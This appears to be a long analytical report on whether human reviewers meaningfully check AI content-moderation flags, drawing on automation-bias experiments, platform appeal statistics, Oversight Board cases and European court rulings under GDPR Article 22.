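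Fatigue is harder to study, because experiments are short. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study checked ten tables, those in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* labelled 20 excerpts each, and the radiologists read 50 mammograms. A moderator in India with 1,500 items to review in a shift gets through 50 in about 16 minutes. The evidence for a fatigue effect is therefore indirect. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which heavy workloads impaired moderators' attention and judgment, and some became very alert to certain violations and less sensitive to others. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people who had worked with an AI felt more bored and less motivated when they returned to working alone. Neither finding shows how many more false flags a reviewer confirms in the seventh hour than in the first.

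### Explanations that persuade

Newer systems give reviewers reasons along with a verdict, which should in principle help because reviewers can check the reasons. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 crowd workers to predict from a short table of facts whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

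Workers who read neutral explanations followed the model more often than those who saw only its prediction, and there was weaker evidence that mildly persuasive explanations had the same effect. None of the explanations made people more accurate. People who saw only the prediction showed some discernment, following it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations weakened this discernment because they raised agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations added little agreement and slowed people down, perhaps because readers found them suspicious. Marusich and colleagues checked explanations from newer models and doubt that they would produce a very different pattern.

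A persuasive explanation can still improve a reviewer's accuracy if the flags are good. Suppose it makes her more likely to confirm any flag, right or wrong, by the same amount *d*. She gains *p* × *d* on the correct flags and loses (1 − *p*) × *d* on the false ones, so her accuracy changes by

*d* × (2*p* − 1)

If *d* is five percentage points, her accuracy rises by 4.7 points on the queue where 97% of flags are right and falls by about 1.8 on the queue where 32.5% are right. She catches fewer of the machine's mistakes in both. At the 70% accuracy of the experiment's model, the gain would be two points, which a study with 80 people for each style could easily miss. So the finding of no improvement is weaker than the finding that explanations don't help people tell good advice from bad.

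The experiment closest to moderation involved ordinary users. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of Facebook's form for reporting illegal content and recruited 450 people in Germany to use it. Each participant viewed a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and chose the provision of German law that each illegal post broke. One group saw a single suggested provision for each illegal post, with a short justification. The suggestion was right for one post and wrong for the other. In this group, 86.7% chose correctly when the suggestion was right, compared with 46.0% when it was wrong.

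A second group instead saw arguments for and against several provisions. When these arguments leaned towards the same wrong provision, 74.0% still chose correctly, compared with 82.0% when the assistance was right. Much of the first group's loss of accuracy therefore came from seeing a single justified answer, not just from that answer being wrong. Plausible errors misled people most, such as suggesting the law on incitement to crime for a post that broke the one on hate speech. People usually noticed when the suggested law had nothing to do with the post. A language model's mistakes about the shopkeeper's photo would probably be plausible, since the slur and the policy on slurs are both real.

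Participants also had to explain their choices in writing. Two trained coders rated the explanations and found no reliable difference in quality between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. People can evidently write a respectable justification for a wrong answer they took from the AI.

Moderators know their rules much better than these users knew German criminal law, so they would probably accept fewer wrong suggestions. But the users typically spent more than three minutes on a decision, and a moderator may have 20 seconds. In that time, a moderator may read the machine's two-sentence explanation instead of the 300-word quarrel it describes.

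Earlier research conflicts on whether an AI's explanations help people, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of fact-checking. Some explanations helped people use an AI more efficiently, while others made them rely on it too much. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But when an explanation contradicted itself, people followed wrong answers less often than when they had no explanation. Suppose the model writes that the shopkeeper's post attacks a group and, a line later, that the caption asks who painted the slur. An attentive reviewer may catch the mistake because of that contradiction, a clue she would lose if the model wrote smoother explanations.

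### When people don't follow the machine

People also reject good advice. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even when it outperformed humans overall. Beck and colleagues, who describe this study, add that people weigh an algorithm's failures more heavily than its successes. In the lie-detection experiment mentioned earlier, people would have been right far more often if they had followed the model. A moderator who has just seen the software flag a picture of sand dunes as nudity may reject its next few flags too quickly, including a correct one.

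Seeing a system's errors doesn't always have this effect. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, but this made no difference to how workers treated the next seven. Workers' existing views of AI mattered more. Among those who had answered a survey about AI and automation a week before the task, workers with more negative views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

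Distrust helped in the experiment because four of the last seven figures were wrong. On a queue where three flags in a hundred are wrong, a sceptic's extra rejections would mostly be of correct flags, so the result doesn't justify hiring sceptics for every queue. A sceptic might still be worth having if you think silencing a lawful speaker is several times worse than missing a violation.

Workers also deferred more to some kinds of error than to others. They caught 82% of simple copying slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of a table, but just 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counted. The rules were on the screen, and workers were free to reject these figures. A moderator will probably likewise reject a flag on a misread word more often than a flag on a post that falls under an exception, like the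 shopkeeper's.

Expertise helps with errors of this second type. Pathologists relied less on the program if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, the more highly trained residents had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias that the less trained did. That estimate comes from a very small group reading written case descriptions. Experience also seems to reduce deference without ending it, since the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still graded most cases wrongly when the suggestion was wrong.

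People may also be selective about which feedback they use. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, had 893 people write notes adding context to political posts, then gave them AI feedback that supported, restated or argued against their notes. People were less likely to engage with feedback that argued against them, but those who did were the most likely to improve their notes. Because participants chose whether to engage, those who did may already have been better writers or more open-minded. This kind of disagreement also requires a person to have formed a view first, and a reviewer who sees the flag before the post may not have done so.

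### What is known about moderators themselves

Li and colleagues call moderators' tendency to over-rely on algorithmic suggestions the "algorithmic compliance effect". They cite earlier research in which this over-reliance weakened independent thinking and brought people's judgments very close to the AI's output. In their own experiment, 50 participants acted as moderators for real disputes between customers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Participants who worked alone showed five biases towards the more powerful party, for instance favouring it when it threatened punishment or claimed to have the rules on its side. Another group saw suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. The suggestions reduced most of these biases and removed one, but strengthened another and introduced a new one.

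The researchers wrote the supposed AI suggestions themselves, based on the judgments of actual moderators, and made sure that they were good. Following them therefore mostly helped, as one would expect when the advice is better than the person's own judgment. The experiment can't show what the same participants would have done with bad advice, which is what matters for false flags.

Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, studied decisions that paid moderators made on the job about ten rude or harmful comments on AOL, an American news portal. An automated system had either published each comment and sent it to a moderator for checking, or held it for a moderator's approval. From his figures, the system published seven and held three. The moderators blocked three of the seven and released one of the three, so they agreed with the system on six of the ten comments. All four disagreements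 concerned hate speech, sexual content or the exposure of private information. The moderators agreed with the system on every comment involving violence or personal attacks.

These moderators clearly did not confirm every machine verdict. But the researchers and the company had picked the comments as typical examples of different violations, so four in ten is not an estimate of how often moderators overrule the system. No one knows what the moderators would have decided without seeing the system's verdict, so the six agreements could be independent judgments, deference or some of each.

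Professional moderators have seen thousands of similar posts and know the rules, which should make them harder to mislead than the people in the other experiments. But they also work faster, for longer, and under supervisors who may punish disagreement, which should make them more likely to accept the machine's verdict. The moderator in India who deleted every word her software marked in yellow was following an instruction, so no psychological bias is needed to explain her decisions. An experiment with volunteers who are free to disagree would not have detected that cause.

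## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes in practice?

Large platforms rarely publish the most direct measure, the share of false flags that reviewers reject before the platform applies a penalty. Meta's tables for Facebook count the posts it removed and how many the software removed alone, but not the flags that reviewers rejected. The evidence from real platforms is therefore indirect, and comes from appeals, outside bodies that decide some cases again, periods when platforms had fewer reviewers, and a few posts whose history somebody has reconstructed.

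### What platforms reverse on appeal

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to hear users' complaints about moderation and requires the largest platforms to report the results. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions since the rules began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. The rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard added up the largest platforms' reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* and found that these platforms had reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million appealed decisions (39%), wholly or in part.

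These totals include online shops, which reverse decisions far more than social networks do. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, compared eight social platforms over the same six months.

| Platform | Complaints a month | Median time to handle one | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 24,630 | 7 hours | 69% |
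| TikTok | 2,512,718 | 1.9 hours | 46% |
| Instagram | 1,413,398 | 12 minutes | 40% |
| Facebook | 1,082,032 | 1.1 hours | 30% |
| Pinterest | 55,237 | 7.3 hours | 28% |
| YouTube | 66,675 | 4 hours | 27% |
| Snapchat | 21,321 | 11 hours | 12% |
| X | 105,156 | 104 hours | 6% |

Some of these percentages are less reliable than they look. Three in four complaints to X never reached a decision, so X reversed roughly 24% of those it decided. For YouTube, Maynard gives 9.6% instead of 27%, but he counts seven million complaints in the half-year, against about 0.4 million in the Danish figures, so the two sets of figures evidently cover different things.

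A reversal means that a person caught a machine's mistake if software made the first decision and a person made the second. But the platforms' reports don't show whether software or a person made either decision, and the Danish centre notes that they don't specify whether people or algorithms handle the complaints.

Instagram handles half of its complaints within 12 minutes, but that speed doesn't show whether people review them. Reviewing 1.4 million complaints a month would take about 33 eight-hour shifts a day at 20 seconds each, or about 196 at two minutes each. Meta has several thousand moderators for the EU, so it could staff this work. The short median could mean that software decides alone, that somebody glances at the post, or that somebody reads it properly soon after the complaint arrives.

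Some appeals never reach a person. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the scores at which its classifiers removed posts from Israel and Gaza. The classifiers took down a post with footage of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), a classifier's score determined both the removal and the rejection of the user's appeal, and no person reviewed either. A table of appeals would count that rejection as an upheld decision.

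A reversal doesn't prove that the first reviewer was careless either, because the second may have more information. On the Board's advice, Meta now lets users who appeal explain why they posted something. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and eight in ten of these users gave an explanation. One in five of those said they had meant to raise awareness. That is more than a million people in a month, though some of them were surely making excuses.

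### What appeals leave out

Most people whose posts a platform removes never complain. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the first half of that year. Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts in the EU, received about 2.25 million complaints about removals, and restored 786,034 posts after a complaint. If *a* is the share of removals that users appeal and *r* the share of appeals that succeed, the share of all removals that Facebook reversed after a complaint is

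*a* × *r* = 9.5% × 34.9% = 3.3%

This is only approximate, because some complaints concern removals from an earlier period.

Appeal figures can't show how many of the other 90% of removals, which users didn't contest, were mistakes. If they were wrong as often as the contested ones, about 35% of everything Facebook removed was a mistake. If they were wrong a tenth as often, the figure is about 6.5%. Many people don't appeal because they know they broke a rule. Others never notice the removal or don't think an appeal is worth the trouble. Complaining too often also carries a risk. Maynard counts about 1.5 million suspensions at YouTube in six months for "manifestly unfounded complaints".

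TikTok's figures show that two honest measures of moderation can differ widely. Social Media Today reports that in late 2025 TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that TikTok said 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". In the same half-year, TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that EU users appealed.

Both can be true. For every million EU users, TikTok took about 293,000 moderation measures a month on its own initiative and received about 14,000 complaints. Reversing 46% of those complaints undoes about 2.2% of the measures, so counting every unreversed decision as correct gives an accuracy of 97.8%, close to TikTok's own figure of 97.6%. The match may be a coincidence, and TikTok may have had people check a proper sample. But if the 97.6% only means that few users won an appeal, it is weak evidence of the machine's accuracy.

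Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) uses a larger denominator. It puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, almost all of which were harmless and never flagged. Meta removed less than 1% of all content, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). If the true figures were 0.1% and 1%, one removal in ten would be wrong. Both figures are upper limits, so the real share could be higher or lower.

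### Removals by software and removals by people

Facebook's report also splits removals by policy and by whether software made them. Together with the complaint figures, these counts allow a rough comparison between decisions made by software alone and decisions that involved people. The percentages below are calculated from Meta's counts for the first half of 2025.

| Policy | Share of removals made by software | Share of complaints that led to restoration |
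|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 77% | 46% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 71% | 41% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 54% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |

Facebook restores least under the last three policies in the table, where people are involved in half or more of the removals. The most natural explanation is that reviewers catch many of the machine's mistakes before the penalty, leaving fewer for appeal. Spam doesn't fit this pattern well, but the table is still the best evidence in these reports that human review helps.

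The 12% could come from good first decisions or from mistakes repeated on appeal. Whether a picture shows a nipple is fairly easy to see on a second look, so appeals catch wrong removals for nudity. Whether a sentence is an insult or a protest depends on context, and the appeal reviewer may work from the same manual and see the same fragment as the first reviewer. The mistake is then counted as a failed appeal, as happened with the Argentine poem on Instagram. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to review a sample of the rejected appeals with the full context.

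Reviewers can reject many flags from users. Meta says people review every notice in which an EU user reports supposedly illegal content on Facebook, except duplicates, which receive the original decision. It received about 654,000 such notices in those six months and acted on about 19%. But a reviewer has more reason to doubt a user's report than a flag from a classifier her employer built, so these notices don't show how she treats the classifier's flags.

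The figures by language are even harder to interpret. Meta publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated removals that it later reverses, and calls it only a rough indicator of accuracy. On Facebook it was 20.6% for Spanish and 23.1% for Italian but 6.4% for Estonian. According to the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, Meta's later report listed 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators for Facebook and Instagram together and three who spoke Estonian. The low Estonian rate may mean that the software is more accurate in Estonian, that it removes less and only when its confidence is high, or that hardly anybody is there to notice its mistakes. Maltese, with one moderator, had the highest rate of all at 24.7%, so staffing alone can't explain the differences.

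### Second opinions from outside

Under the Digital Services Act, users can also take a dispute to an independent body. The fullest figures are in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre asks the platform for the post and judges whether the platform's decision followed its own rules, including any exceptions for human rights.

The centre issued more than 10,200 decisions in the year. In 7,378 of them, or 72%, the platform never sent the post, so the centre found for the user by default. It examined the content in just over 2,900 cases and overturned the platform in 59% of them. Including the defaults would raise the rate to 88%, but a default shows only that the platform didn't respond. Maynard reports that out-of-court bodies together decided 85.5% of 7,770 disputes against the platforms in the second half of 2025. Defaults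 probably account for much of that figure too, so his conclusion that platforms "lose badly" when outsiders review their decisions is too strong.

Even the 59% combines different kinds of decision. The centre overturned 52% of the removals it examined, 63% of the decisions to leave a reported post up, and 35% of the account suspensions. Most of the disputes were about posts left up, and many of these came from campaign groups that collect clear examples. Three anti-hate-speech groups sent more than a thousand of the cases the centre examined and won 68% of them.

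The gap between the centre and the platforms is still large. When users complained that Facebook had left up a post they had reported, Meta reversed its decision about 10% of the time, while the centre disagreed with Facebook in 55% of such cases. Some gap was to be expected, because Meta hears from everyone who reports a post out of dislike and the centre hears only from the few who persist. Meta may also tend to stick to its first decision when it reviews a post again. Nobody can say how much each factor contributes, because the centre doesn't see a random sample of the complaints that Meta rejects.

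The centre can also be wrong about a post. Its rulings aren't binding, and of more than a thousand on the three groups' cases, it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. The platforms rejected the rest or didn't reply. When the centre overturns a platform's decision, that shows only that two reviewers disagreed, though the centre's reviewer had far more time, with cases taking 65 days on average.

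Some of the disagreements are clear-cut. In December 2025 a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude although both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. Any reviewer who knew the rule could have seen in a few seconds that the nipples were blurred as required. But the centre doesn't say whether a person at Meta ever looked at the photo, so the removal can't be attributed to a reviewer's mistake.

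Posts that were left up may never have had a human reviewer. digiQ, a Slovak group, brought disputes about posts, mostly in Slovak, that contained slurs and calls to violence against Roma people, migrants and others. It won 84% of the disputes the centre could examine. The centre says the automated filters had missed these posts or the posts had not been assessed at all.

### When platforms have fewer reviewers

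Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, platforms suddenly lost their reviewers while the software kept running, which created something like an experiment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued in April 2020 that the automation platforms were rushing to adopt should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) drop the hope that it would be temporary.

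The recent cuts are slower but large. TikTok's moderators for the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Drecksler (2026) reports that Meta's fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 by the end of August. Comparing appeal results before and after such cuts can be badly misleading.

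Let *w* be the share of appealed removals that really were mistakes. As before, *q* is the share of mistakes a reviewer catches and *c* the share of correct decisions she confirms. The share of appeals that succeed is then

*w* × *q* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *c*)

If half of the appealed removals are wrong and appeal reviewers have a *q* of 0.85 and a *c* of 0.9, then 47.5% of appeals succeed. If the platform then cuts staff and the remaining reviewers are so hurried that *q* falls to 0.5, only 30% succeed. The platform could present this drop of more than a third in the overturn rate as progress, even though the software has made as many mistakes as before. For the same reason, LinkedIn's 69% in the table above may reflect poor first decisions or unusually thorough appeal reviews.

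Changes in the opposite direction are rarer, but the Oversight Board describes one. Instagram's nudity classifier had removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer, with no person involved. It failed to detect the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image. Meta's rules allow such pictures. After the Board took up the case, Meta changed its systems to look for signs of a breast cancer context. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send to human reviewers an additional 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. The Board does not say how many of them the reviewers left up.

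### A speech that software flagged 45 times

The fullest record of people disagreeing over a machine's flag comes from Pakistan. In May 2023 a small news outlet posted a ten-minute video on Facebook of a politician speaking in Urdu in parliament. He described what he called an ancient Egyptian tradition of sacrificing people to stop the Nile from flooding, and recalled saying that the country would not heal until public officials, including the military, were hanged. He counted himself among the guilty. The caption included the remark about hanging and a reference to the strong reaction in parliament.

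According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's software identified the post as a possible violation 45 times between June and September and created a report each time. Ordinary reviewers looked at two of these reports. The first reviewer found no violation, and the second found that the post broke the rule against violence and incitement. The post stayed up pending another review because the outlet belonged to cross-check, a Meta programme that gives certain accounts an additional review. Meta's policy and subject experts then decided that the post broke no rule. Meta referred the case to the Board, which agreed with them.

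Both the company and the Board eventually concluded that the post was clearly allowed. A news outlet was reporting a speech, which the rules permit, and the threat was a figure of speech. One reviewer had caught the machine's mistake, but her decision didn't protect the post from the next flag.

Repeated flags can get a lawful post removed even when reviewers are good. If one confirmation is enough to remove a post, and each reviewer rejects 85% of false flags, as in the earlier example, a lawful post has an 85% chance of surviving one review, a 72% chance of surviving two and a 20% chance of surviving ten. If each of the 45 reports had gone to a different reviewer making independent mistakes, the post's chance of survival would have been less than one in a thousand. Meta's reviewers looked at only two, and the second review still went against the post. It stayed up because the outlet was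 in cross-check. A shopkeeper without that status would presumably have had her post removed.

The second reviewer may have made the mistake for lack of time, since the video would take five minutes to watch even at double speed, but the Board doesn't report how long either reviewer spent on it. The facts were available to anyone who watched the video or understood political speech in Urdu. The Board's experts explained that Pakistani politicians often use provocative language of this kind, which a reviewer outside Pakistan might not know.

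Reviewers' limited authority is the better documented problem. Meta told the Board that reviewers working at scale have difficulty telling a credible threat from heated rhetoric, and that its expert teams made that judgment here after the case reached them. Ordinary reviewers could apply one exception, for threats shared to raise awareness, which was already in the internal guidelines but not yet in the public rules. Meta's definition required content that "clearly seeks to inform and educate", and a caption repeating the call to hang officials may not have seemed to qualify. The record neither suggests nor rules out that the second reviewer was unwilling to reject a flag. The rules alone can't explain the mistake, since the first reviewer decided correctly under the same rules.

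Escalating a case to experts can delay the decision. In another Pakistani case, the Oversight Board's *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024), Meta took 18 months to reach a final decision on an Urdu video, which people had viewed 21.8 million times by then. The Board was alarmed by the delay and questioned whether Meta had enough resources for Urdu videos. A majority thought the documentary should stay up, but a minority would have removed it because it showed victims' names and faces, so in their view the delay allowed 18 months of harm.

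### Two reviewers and one vague word

Two reviewers can agree with a flag and both be wrong. In one Oversight Board case, two reviewers had decided that a news post praised an organisation that Meta lists as dangerous. Meta's rules forbid such praise but allow people to report on these groups. The Board found the removal wrong but could understand the reviewers' decision, because both the public rule and their internal guidance defined "praise" so broadly.

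The record allows a partial answer here. Reviewers with more time or confidence would have read the same definition. They could have used the exception for reporting, but only if they recognised that it outweighed a definition that seemed to cover the post. Counting the second reviewer as independent evidence would be a mistake.

Software can also spread a person's mistake. A human reviewer wrongly added the Colombian cartoon to Meta's bank of forbidden images, and the Board concluded from the case that automation amplifies individual reviewers' errors.

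### Account bans without the post

Wrongful account bans cause some of the loudest complaints about rubber-stamping but are the least documented. In the first half of 2025, Facebook terminated 108.7 million accounts in the EU, 97% of them automatically. Most were presumably fake accounts whose makers didn't protest. Meta received 3.8 million complaints and restored 861,537 accounts, which is under 1% of the terminations but 23% of the complaints. Because software closed nearly all the accounts, the restorations mostly correct the machine's decisions, but it isn't clear from Meta's figures whether people or better software corrected them.

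Outside review can correct moderation mistakes when platforms share the disputed content, but they rarely do. In March 2025, a Romanian user whom TikTok had banned for hate speech went to Appeals Centre Europe. TikTok sent the post in May, the centre found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok carried out the ruling. Meta, however, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

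The centre says that platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the rest. Sometimes they reply that they can't locate the post, although the user has sent all the details agreed on for finding it. Sometimes they send only the short biography from the user's profile. If Meta has the post and won't share it, the reviewer who confirmed the ban may still have judged it carefully. If Meta can't find the post, whoever handled the user's internal appeal may not have seen it either, and would have confirmed the ban without the evidence for it. The 35% overturn rate for suspensions comes from fewer than 150 cases in which the platform produced the evidence. It can't be extended to the thousands in which the platform didn't, because a platform that chooses what to send may send its stronger cases, and one that sends whatever it can find may have kept better records of some kinds of violation than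 of others.

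## What does the law require of the person who reviews?

A person's involvement in a decision has legal consequences under European and British data protection law, the EU's Digital Services Act and American criminal procedure. But these laws cover different decisions and require different things of the person, so a review that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

### Decisions that software takes alone

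Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still let software make such decisions if it needs them to perform a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly agreed. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention.

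Article 22 therefore doesn't require a platform to have a person review every account ban. The article doesn't apply if a person really decides. If software decides, the platform must find an exception that covers the ban, tell users that it automates these decisions, explain the logic, and usually provide a human reviewer on request. A platform whose reviewers rubber-stamp its bans would escape all these duties without anyone exercising judgment, which is what worried Wagner.

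In joint guidelines that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes, European data protection authorities write that a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". They expect the reviewer to be competent and to consider all the data relevant to the decision. When companies assess the risks of the system, the authorities also want them to record how far a person takes part, and at what stage.

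The guidelines don't specify how much human involvement is enough. The Dutch regulator published guidance on this in July 2025, after a public consultation (*Better decision-making with AI*, 2025). The guidance has four parts, on people, technology, process and governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. It covers reviewers' workload and their authority to override the software. The regulator also asks organisations to monitor how often reviewers do so.

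In its consultation draft of March 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that a reviewer should be free to consider facts the software did not use, and may sometimes need to contact the person concerned. In one of its examples, software marks a warehouse worker as underperforming because he clocked in late, and the reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment. The reviewers who saw one image of the Argentine poem did not have that freedom. The regulator also warned that a red risk score can suggest guilt before anyone has looked at the evidence, and that a screen with only "yes" and "no" can rule out a solution that a person would have found without the software.

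The draft says that the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful her intervention is, but it sets no specific time because there is "no ideal time unit" and the right amount depends on the context. It treats daily targets as a reason for concern. Its main illustration is Wagner's account of Facebook's moderators, who had a few seconds per item, so the regulator evidently had moderation in mind. Still, a quota of 20 seconds per item would not by itself make a decision solely automated. A regulator would have to ask what the reviewers needed to see and whether 20 seconds was enough to see it.

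The draft is more specific about authority. Employment advisers in Poland could correct the profiles that an algorithm gave to jobseekers, but they rarely did. Their handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The regulator wants organisations to judge the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy targets that moderators describe. A moderator who loses a bonus for departing from the expected answer has much the same reason as the Polish advisers to leave the machine's output unchanged.

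The draft cites an Austrian court ruling that a company must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. The regulator adds that the organisation must keep responsibility for the outcome and not shift it onto the reviewer. The draft is advice and describes itself as a tool, not a checklist. It doesn't settle what a company must prove when somebody claims that its reviewers only rubber-stamp.

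### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

An Amsterdam court faced that question after Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their work through the app. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told each driver that the decision was final, and three of the four messages gave no details of the alleged fraud. Uber's software had raised the fraud signals, but the company said a risk team then made the decisions.

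The court of first instance accepted this in 2021. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that in Dutch civil procedure a statement counts as proven if the other side doesn't contest it, and the drivers hadn't contested Uber's account of the team. The court therefore concluded that Uber's decisions were not solely automated.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal came to the opposite conclusion. Uber maintained that one or more people in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, the judges found that Uber had not shown this work to be much more than a symbolic act. Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after the first warning and temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the ban permanent. WageIndicator's summary ends by stating that meaningful human intervention had taken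 place, which contradicts its account of the finding. But BDK Advokati reports that the court found the decisions solely automated, and Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, reports that the court rejected Uber's reliance on its "humans in the loop".

The court had asked, in effect, for cases in which the review could have gone the other way. This is close to the counterfactual test, and it is a fair request to make of a large company. If 98% of a company's fraud flags are correct and its reviewers reject 85% of the wrong ones, they should reject about 17 wrong flags in every thousand. If a company has reviewed a thousand flags and can't describe one that its staff rejected, either its software is remarkably accurate or its reviewers aren't really reviewing. A company with 30 cases might have no rejected flags to describe even if its reviewers were careful.

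Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the court found Uber had not complied with the April ruling. It ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. The penalties were for withholding information from the drivers, not for rubber-stamping.

### Which penalties are serious enough?

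Losing one's work is clearly a significant effect. Most moderation penalties are much less severe, and Article 22 doesn't apply to a penalty without a significant effect, however little the reviewer did. Under the joint European guidelines, an effect is significant if it is great or important enough to deserve attention. The decision must be capable of considerably affecting someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, having a long or permanent effect, or, in the extreme case, excluding people or discriminating against them.

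The most useful ruling for social media concerns a five-day restriction on X (formerly Twitter). Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, posted about criticism of a European plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. His post linked to a news article and contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection system flagged it, and X hid his account and posts from its search results without telling him. He found out because other users couldn't find him. After a further review, X lifted the restriction because it had been wrong, again without telling him.

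In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court found that X's decision to restrict a user's account was solely automated (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). X had argued that people set the detection system's parameters, but the judge replied that it didn't matter who had made the system, because nobody had taken part in the decision. Human involvement requires a person who assesses the restriction, has the authority to test and change it, and takes all the relevant data into account.

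The judge also considered the effect significant. Mekić used the account to present himself professionally, so losing reach affected his work, and the restriction linked him to child abuse. If X had reported him to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives such reports, he could have faced a criminal complaint and perhaps been refused entry to the United States. X denied having reported him, and the judge found insufficient evidence that it had, but still took these possible consequences into account.

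This reasoning applies to more of ordinary moderation than the Uber case does. Many platforms show a flagged post to fewer people while it waits for review, and the ruling implies that this temporary reduction can be a solely automated decision, even if a careful reviewer later undoes it. But not every demotion would count as significant. If Mekić had used the account only to follow football and the software had suspected him of spam, it would be much harder to find an effect on his work or reputation.

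The shopkeeper's case depends on what the platform removes. If it deletes her one photograph, she loses a complaint about a slur, which matters to her but probably doesn't alter her circumstances considerably. If it bans the account through which she takes orders, her position resembles Mekić's. The reviewer, who sees a picture and a caption, may have no idea whether the user takes orders through the account.

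In Mekić's case, the court gave X a month to tell him about the automated decision, the logic behind it and its likely consequences, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. The judge faulted X for not having told him this, but not for restricting the account while it investigated, because a platform has a responsibility to protect its users. IRIS, a European legal newsletter, reports that a court in Ghent also tested Meta's conduct against Article 22, in a Belgian case about a shadowban (a restriction that hides a user without notice). According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, the court concluded that Meta had broken the GDPR by not disclosing that it used automated decision-making or how this worked.

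The GDPR may change. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. On 5 March 2026 a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, decided to seek advice on how the proposal would affect constitutional and fundamental rights, including the protection of personal data. The Omnibus was still a proposal at that point, and the rulings on Uber and X are based on the existing Article 22.

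### The British version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. New Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026, define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The European authorities had left that test to guidelines. The new articles also reverse the default, so a company may take significant decisions by software alone if it provides safeguards, unless a restriction applies.

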